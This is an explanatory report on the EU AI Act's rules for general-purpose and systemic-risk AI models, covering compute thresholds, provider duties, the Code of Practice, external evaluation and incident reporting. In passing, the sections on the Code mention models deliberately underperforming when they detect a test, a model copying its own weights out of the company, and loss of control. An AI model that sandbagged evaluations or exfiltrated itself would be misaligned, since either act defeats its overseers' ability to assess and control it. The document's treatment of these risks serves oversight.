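# Oversight of frontier AI models in the EU and the UK since AI Act enforcement began

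## The rules for frontier models in the EU and the bodies that enforce them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages across the 27 member states. Most of its rules cover products that use AI, such as chatbots or tools that score loan applicants. One chapter covers the large models that many of those products are built on. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to investigate and fine the companies that develop these models. In the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, a government institute tests the most capable models by agreement with their developers, and existing regulators handle AI within their own fields.

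People commonly call the most capable models "frontier models", but the Act has no category of that name. The Act treats models and products separately, and its categories make sense only with that distinction in mind.

### Models and systems

A language model such as GPT-5, from the American company OpenAI, takes in text and generates more text. Suppose a retailer adds a chat window, instructions about its returns policy and a filter for abusive messages to GPT-5, then puts the result on its website. The retailer has made an AI system, and GPT-5 is the model inside it. Under *Recital 97* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced in a public guide by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, a model needs "further components, such as for example a user interface" before it becomes a system. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. The retailer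 is a downstream provider, a company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system.

The boundary between model and system is less clear in the Act than in this example. Its 68 definitions, listed in the European Commission's *Article 3*, include "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" alone. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports a similar gap beyond the Act. Definitions of a model are scarce and often depend on the definition of a system, which is awkward for a law that has to divide duties between the makers of each. A chat window is plainly an addition to the model, but it is harder to say where the model ends when a developer sells it bundled with web search, memory and safety filters through one programming interface.

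The Act puts general-purpose models under the European Commission and leaves most systems to national authorities, largely because of the models' reach. The Commission notes in its questions and answers on these models that they form the basis for a range of systems in Europe and worldwide. A fault in one model can therefore appear in thousands of products at once. If each member state supervised models, 27 authorities could ask the same company for the same files and reach different conclusions. Much more depends on the use with a system such as a hiring tool, and a national authority is closer to the employer that runs it and the people who apply for the jobs. EU countries also already had authorities that check products on sale, under a 2019 regulation to which the AI Act refers.

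Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, calls the result a hybrid and contrasts it with EU data protection law. National authorities enforce that law and must cooperate on cross-border cases. Marcelin also reports a worry among researchers that national enforcement still dominates under the AI Act, which could make enforcement uneven across countries.

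One exception is when the same company makes both the model and the system. The Commission then generally supervises both, as with ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. A national authority still supervises the retailer's chatbot, even though the model inside may be identical.

### Three categories

The Act sorts models by what they can do and systems by what people use them for.

A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. Marcelin's examples are GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3, the last from a French company. Providers of these models must document certain information for the authorities and for downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models have lighter duties unless their models belong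 to the higher tier.

That upper tier is the *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, or systemic-risk model. It rests on two definitions in Article 3. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities shown by the leading general-purpose models. A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably damage public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that depend on it. A model enters the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above a certain amount of training compute, or if the Commission designates it.

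Providers in this tier must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

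The systemic-risk tier is the Act's nearest match to "frontier model", and the Commission often calls the models in it "the most advanced models". But the tier's training-compute threshold stays the same as the field advances, so it can include models that nobody in the industry would still call frontier models. A frontier model can also fall outside the Act if its developer never offers it in the EU.

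*High-risk AI systems* fall under the other half of the law. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). Others are high-risk because they are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components in those products. The Act also bans a short list of practices, sets transparency rules for chatbots and generated content, and treats the many remaining systems as minimal risk.

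The AI Act classifies models and the tools built on them by different criteria, so a tool's risk category doesn't depend on its model's. A systemic-risk model can power a recipe assistant that raises no regulatory concern, and a high-risk hiring tool can run on a small model that does one task. When a company builds a hiring tool on GPT-5, OpenAI answers to the Commission for the model, and the company answers to a national authority for the tool.

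### Who does what

Six kinds of body matter for frontier models.

- The European Commission alone can enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, including those with systemic risk.
- The AI Office is the part of the Commission that does this work. In law the two are the same: wherever the Act mentions the Office, it means the Commission.
- The Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts, advises the AI Office and national authorities, and can send the Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a risk at EU level.
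- The AI Board brings together one representative from each member state to advise and coordinate; it has no enforcement powers of its own.
- Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check AI systems already on the market, and they can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.
- Sector regulators, such as those for banking or medicines, apply their own field's law to companies that use AI, and in some cases they also do the market surveillance under the AI Act.

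Other bodies have peripheral roles. An advisory forum includes industry, academia and civil society, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI systems that EU institutions use.

Shortly before the Commission's new enforcement powers took effect, a Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office had 145 staff across six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Her figure is close to the size of the compliance team alone. Including the safety team would roughly double it, and much of the technical judgement about frontier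 models presumably has to come from that team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

National enforcement was even less developed in early 2026. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the European Commission had listed contact points for eight of the 27 member states. In its August announcement, the Commission was still reminding governments that enforcement depends on their naming authorities and giving those authorities enough resources.

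### British and other foreign companies

The UK is not a member state, so the Act places no duties on its government or on companies that trade only within the UK. The Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, including British companies, and the Future of Life Institute stresses that the provider's location makes no difference. "Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time, whether paid or free.

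A London developer with customers only in Britain therefore has no duties to the AI Office. If it offers its model in the EU, it has the same duties as a French competitor and usually also needs a representative in the EU. *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that companies from outside the EU must appoint this representative by written mandate before they offer a model there. Some open-source models are exempt. The representative requirement also applies to OpenAI and Google.

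### The timetable and the AI Omnibus

The EU has already changed the Act's dates once, through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Date | What applies |
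|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, including systemic-risk models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those providers; transparency rules for AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
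| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

The preamble to the Omnibus gives two reasons for the delay. Technical standards, which would set out in detail how companies should comply, were late, and the national authorities were not in place on time. Marcelin's count of eight contact points supports at least the second reason.

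None of this postponed the rules for models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the August 2026 powers, and it gives the same deadline of 2 August 2027 for older models. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* omits that deadline, but it still applies, because the Omnibus changes other parts of the article on transitional periods and not the paragraph on older models. Leading developers often replace their best models, so the extra time probably matters little at the frontier.

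Because of the delay, the rules for models apply before the high-risk requirements for AI systems, which start in December 2027. If a hiring tool built on GPT-5 treats applicants unfairly, the Commission can already ask OpenAI about the model, but the national authority cannot yet hold the toolmaker to the high-risk requirements. The bans and the transparency rules already apply.

### New powers over existing duties

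The Commission announced in August 2026 that it had started enforcing the Act. This added no new obligations for model providers, whose duties had applied since 2 August 2025, but the law had given them a year before anyone could penalise a breach. During that year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), companies developing the most advanced models already had to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office received information from them and discussed their practices in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It could ask for improvements but could not formally require them. Now it can demand documents and access to a model, order changes, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

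Some new duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but they apply to AI systems rather than models. Chatbot providers, for example, must now tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

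## Deciding which models and companies are covered

Before the Commission checks anything, each developer has to determine whether its model is general-purpose, whether the model belongs to the systemic-risk tier, and whether the developer counts as the provider of a model on the EU market. The first two answers depend mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

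The Act contains only the higher of the two compute figures, 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a model is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk tier. The lower figure, 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that follows another reading risks a dispute with the body that can fine it.

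### General-purpose models

The definition in Article 3 requires "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks, but gives no way to measure either. The European Commission considered a list of qualifying tasks unworkable, so it chose a proxy. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (including code and speech) or turn text into images or video. This threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers set during training) on a large amount of data.

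The proxy has exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP generates text and exceeds the compute threshold, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe. The Commission treats models that only generate music or sharpen images the same way. A model that doesn't meet the proxy is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it shows significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks well.

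### Estimating training compute

For many large language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Here it is for two hypothetical models:

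| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 30 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Above 10²³ (general-purpose)? | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10²⁵ (presumed systemic-risk)? | Yes | No |

The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error margin of 30%, a margin that would not change either result. Providers can also estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

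The choice of which compute to count affects the total more than the method used to estimate it. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so a provider must include any later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments that only informed its researchers. The small model would cross 10²⁵ FLOP if its developer used another 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on further training, more than four times the original amount.

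Neither compute figure appears to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this looks like an error, since the Commission issued them on 18 July 2025. There is more pressure to change the higher threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must adjust it when technological developments make that necessary, and can do so without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models could pass 10²⁵ within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. In an undated overview, the Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review". Raising it to 10²⁶, for example, would remove the presumption for the large model above.

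### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for a big training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the run starts. The developer of the large model would therefore usually notify the Commission before there was a finished model to examine. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate. The developer of the small model does not have to notify the Commission, but it must keep track of its compute in case later training takes the model past the threshold.

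The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification. It may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced current models, using benchmark results or forecasts and details of the model's size, architecture and data. The provider bears the burden of proof. Safeguards don't count as a reason for exclusion, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that need ongoing management. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

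This procedure partly compensates for an old threshold. The bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model can exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and still have a good case for leaving the tier. But under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider has to show that its model is an exception. If tens of models exceed the threshold, many of them well behind the leading models, the AI Office could spend much of its limited staff time on individual exceptions that a higher threshold would make unnecessary.

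The Commission can also designate a model for the tier, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by Prighter, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission also mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The extra duties start when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

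The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but didn't. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for the systemic-risk tier, and the provider can be fined. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

A model that matches frontier capabilities with less than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute belongs in the systemic-risk tier as soon as it has those capabilities, but under the guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify. The provider may be subject to the full set of duties without having to tell the Commission that the model exists, so the AI Office has to find such models through its own monitoring or through the Scientific Panel.

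### Providers and the EU market

A company that pays another firm to develop a model is still the provider if it offers the model under its own name. When a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the developer, not the repository's host, is the provider. The European Commission normally treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider of a model the consortium develops.

A model can reach the EU market as a download, through a programming interface or cloud service, inside a phone app, or as a copy on a customer's own servers. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to a model that a company never releases. The exception for purely internal use in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) does not cover systemic-risk models.

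The Act is harder to apply to foreign companies when their models reach the EU indirectly. Suppose a developer in California supplies a model to an app company in Singapore, which sells its app in France. Under the guidelines, the Californian developer has placed a model on the EU market, although it never dealt with anyone there. It can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding use in the EU. If the Singaporean company sells the app in France anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document how the model was trained, probably without the records to do so. Whichever company is the provider usually needs a representative in the EU too.

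### Companies that retrain someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model on their own data, but few become providers of a general-purpose model by doing so, because the European Commission counts them as providers only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the large model above, a third of 3.6 × 10²⁵ is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Munich company that continued training all of the model's parameters would reach that threshold after about 5 trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The company would then become the provider of the modified model, which would be presumed to be a systemic-risk model because the original is one. It would have to notify the Commission and take on the upper tier's duties, although its documentation, copyright policy and training summary would need to cover only the modification.

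If the Munich company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the bar for becoming a provider is instead a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.4 trillion tokens for this model. So when a developer keeps its compute figures secret, a company that retrains the model can become a provider with little more than a quarter of the training otherwise needed.

The one-third rule is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a poor guide to systemic risk, because fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take very little compute and still make the model much more dangerous. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications. This implies that the original provider should foresee many of the smaller ones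 and include them in its own risk assessment.

It can also be unclear who modified a model, or whether the model itself was modified. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* points out that some changes may affect only the surrounding system. For instance, adding a search tool to a chatbot may change what the product can do, but it uses no training compute. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the developer may still control the weights, the learned values of the parameters. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment. Further training by the original developer adds to the existing model's compute and doesn't create a new model.

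### What open release exempts

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Releasing the weights does not by itself exempt a provider from any obligations under the Act. For an exemption, the European Commission also requires public information about the model's architecture and use, and a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. Licences that limit use to research or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users do not qualify. A licence may still include proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

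The provider can't make money from access to the model either. Offering it only through a paid website, or one that carries advertising, counts as monetisation. So does requiring users to provide personal data, unless the provider needs the data solely for security. The provider can still sell optional support and premium versions, provided the open model remains free to use.

If the developer of the small model met all these conditions, it would not need to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or downstream providers, or have a representative in the EU. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train the model. The developer of the large model would get no exemption, however open its licence, unless it successfully contested the model's classification.

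### Capability without training compute

Training compute appeals to regulators in large part because it is easy to estimate in advance. The Commission acknowledges that it is less reliable as a measure of capability, and the relationship between compute and capability weakens as developers find more efficient ways to train models.

When a developer distills a model, training it to imitate a stronger one, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the stronger model. Suppose a large model with 400 billion parameters wrote 1 trillion of a small model's 10 trillion training tokens, and the developer kept that text private. Generating it would take about 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP. This would raise the small model's total to only 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below the threshold, although the large model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Counting the large model's training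 compute in full would bring many modest models into the tier. But excluding it means that a capable distilled model may enter the tier only if someone assesses its capabilities.

Models can also become more capable after training. A developer can let a model work longer on each problem, or connect it to a web browser and a code editor, without adding to its training compute. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that the risks of models and systems stay fairly stable over time. It finds this assumption brittle for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Commission can consider a model's tools when designating it, but it must decide on each model individually, whereas the compute threshold applies automatically.

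### ESM3 and other specialised models

Specialised models raise a different problem, because only a general-purpose model can be classed as a systemic-risk model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. The two larger ones, with 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through an interface with safety filters.

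Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They want its provider to be required to assess and reduce that risk, as providers in the systemic-risk tier are. But ESM3 neither takes in nor produces human language, so it does not meet the Commission's proxy for a general-purpose model. They conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.

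Their compute figure for the smallest version of ESM3 needs correcting. They give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with 771 billion training tokens, but the usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ (6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens), less than a hundredth of that. Their figure is much closer to the formula's result for the 98-billion-parameter version. Unless EvolutionaryScale trained the small model on the full data at least 15 times, the downloadable ESM3 fails to meet the 10²³ FLOP threshold as well as the language requirement. This makes it even less likely to qualify under the proxy, but it also weakens the claim that every version easily exceeds the compute threshold.

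The Act's text supports regulating ESM3 more than the guidelines do. The definition in Article 3 doesn't mention language. Recital 98 in the preamble suggests treating models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, which describes even the smallest ESM3 model. Qureshi and colleagues also point out that Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output type that the Commission can consider when designating a model. They don't discuss the guidelines' exception for models that miss the proxy but still show significant generality, which the Commission could use without revising anything.

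The Commission would still have to show that predicting structures, generating sequences and annotating functions are a "wide range of distinct tasks" and not variations on one specialism. The guidelines suggest otherwise, since they give models of weather or physical systems as examples of narrow models. Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences doesn't settle the matter, because the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, and the reference could equally describe a chatbot that also processes DNA sequences. The Commission would then need to establish that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The evidence for that is thin so far. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings of the seven steps are subjective, and they cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world risk.

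Designation therefore looks legally possible but open to challenge, and ESM3 remains outside the tier in practice until the Commission attempts it. Qureshi and colleagues see designation as the easiest short-term remedy and would also revise the guidelines, for example to recognise generality within a single field. They also suggest using other laws, such as export controls, or amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would be slower, but it is the only one of their proposals that would let the Commission regulate a protein model under the Act without having to argue that it is general-purpose.

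## What a developer must document, test and report

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has four duties under Article 53 of the AI Act, and providers of systemic-risk models have four more under Article 55. The Act describes most of these duties only briefly, and the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and civil society. The Code is voluntary, but providers can follow it to show they meet their duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

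### Duties for every general-purpose model

A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the computing resources and energy it used. It submits the documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The provider must also tell downstream providers what the model can and cannot do, so that a company building a hiring tool on GPT-5, for example, can meet its own obligations. The Code includes a standard form for recording this information.

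The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Rights holders in the EU can opt out of having their work copied for data mining, and the policy must cover how the provider detects and respects those opt-outs.

Finally, the provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The AI Office issued a six-page template in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the template covers the model and its types of data, the sources of that data (such as public datasets, scraped websites, users and other AI models), and how the provider handled opt-outs and illegal content. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

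This is the easiest of the four duties for outsiders to check, and early compliance was poor. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched developers' websites, model repositories and technical reports. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models since the template came out. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements. The Commission couldn't yet fine the companies, which have until August 2027 to publish summaries for their older models.

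The researchers found four summaries from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled the template. One researcher scored each against up to 242 questions, and a second checked the scores.

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% | 97% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% | 95% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88% | 71% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% | 86% |
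| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% | 25% |

These totals don't match the study's method of averaging the scores for each section of the template, which would give SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness, not 86%. Apertus would still come first and Phi-4 last. Under the template's question about training on public data, Microsoft's document has a statement that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information. The researchers were not sure that Microsoft meant the document as its official summary.

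The high scores show that a developer can complete the template, but they are weaker evidence of how hard that is for the largest companies. Bria AI, for instance, trains only on licensed data and so has relatively little to disclose.

### The Code's timetable for systemic-risk models

The four additional duties for systemic-risk models cover evaluation, risk management, incident reporting and security. The Code's longest chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, turns them into ten commitments. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would need the chapter.

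Suppose the developer of the large model from the previous section has signed the Code and plans to release the model in the EU on 1 March 2027. Its main deadlines would be:

| Date | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and by 15 February at the latest | Approve its safety and security framework |
| Within five business days of approval | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework |
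| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment, normally with external evaluators |
| 1 March | Give the AI Office the model report |
| 22 March | Deliver the full report, if the company has used the permitted delay |
| 1 September | Update the report, if the model is still among its most capable and has changed |

### The framework and the limits on risk

The framework sets the company's rules for all its systemic-risk models. It describes how the company tests for risks during development, how much risk it accepts, what safeguards it will add as models become more capable, and who is responsible. It also includes an estimate of when the company will have a model that reaches the next level of risk. The company must review the framework at least once a year and record every change in a changelog.

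For each model, the company first identifies the systemic risks. These always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The company must also look for others, such as risks to public health, and write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

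The developer then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must bring out the model's full abilities. If a criminal group could give the model hacking tools and let it retry a task hundreds of times, the testers must give it at least equivalent tools and as many attempts. They must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

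To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For example, a cyber tier might begin where a model can break into a simulated company network in half of its attempts. If the model succeeds in 40% of attempts, it is below that tier. But the company must also leave a safety margin, because better tools could raise the success rate after release and the tests may have missed some of the model's ability.

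The company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and assess the risks again. The company chooses the tier, the test and the margin, and must justify them to the AI Office. The Code doesn't set a figure for the tier.

### Safeguards and internal responsibility

Safety measures can include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving access only to vetted users at first. These measures have to withstand further training by an attacker and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

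The company must plan how to protect the model's weights from theft, at a minimum by insiders and by a criminal team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include the model, which might try to copy its own weights out of the company. This minimum excludes state-backed hackers, but the company must also plan for any other attackers it expects.

The Code also separates responsibilities within the company. An executive such as the head of research can manage the risks, but the executive who monitors how they are managed must not also run research or product development. A board committee or another independent body oversees the process, and someone such as the head of internal audit reports to it on whether the process is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these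 rules and gives a checklist for assigning the roles.

### External evaluators

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model before release, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially add to the risk. New frontier models usually score higher than their predecessors, so they will rarely qualify.

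The second exception is for a company that can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is also a suitable period for most evaluations. A company that holds a 20-day call and then allows 20 days for testing therefore has to start about eight weeks before release.

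Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. They must also be independent of the company in finances, operations and management. The definition leaves open whether a fee for the evaluation counts as financial dependence, and the company chooses the evaluator.

The AI Office is trying to make these requirements more precise. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifying parts of it, including the criteria for financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office published its response in October but said its views could still change.

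### The model report and monitoring after release

The model report compiles the assessment of one model for the AI Office. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It also includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and any available reports from the external evaluators. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

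The company can send the full report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. It must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for releasing the model and any information about wider changes in risk. This report doesn't have to include the detailed test results or the external evaluators' reports. In the example above, the public could use the model for three weeks before the AI Office received the evidence behind the decision to release it.

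After release, the company monitors how people use the model. It must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. It can't take legal action against evaluators who follow the access rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If new evidence seriously undermines the case for release, the company must update the model report.

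### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines for the first report, which goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
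| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If it learns on 1 June that hackers used its model in a serious breach in April, the first report is due by 6 June. Indirect involvement counts, and so does a reasonable suspicion that the model played a part.

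The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, with an analysis of the cause, is due within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the Code, a near miss (a serious incident that could have happened but didn't) is a reason to reassess the model, but it has no separate reporting deadline.

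### Who has signed, and what signing changes

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported a slightly higher number of initial signatories in August 2025 and that Meta had already declined to sign. Meta was still not on the Commission's list a year later.

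The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named three Chinese companies, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, as non-signatories in early 2026. Like other foreign providers, they have the same duties for any model they offer in the EU, whether or not they sign the code.

Signing the Code mainly changes how a company proves compliance. The Commission and the AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to do this, which gives signatories more legal certainty and less paperwork. The Act reserves a presumption of conformity for companies that follow European harmonised standards, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also uses that term for the benefit signatories get. A signatory can still break the law and face a fine. A company that hasn't signed must demonstrate compliance by other means. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph,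 2026) notes that such a company can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

When a company publishes a model's weights, people who download them can remove the safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. The assessment before release therefore matters more than it does for a model that stays on the company's servers. The Act's open-source exemptions don't cover systemic-risk models, and some companies that publish weights, such as Mistral AI, have signed the Code. The Code's security requirements end when the weights become public. They also don't apply to any model that is less capable than one already available for download, so more models will be exempt as open-weight models improve.

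### What published frameworks show

Companies send model reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Researchers have more public information about frameworks, since many companies published one before the Code existed.

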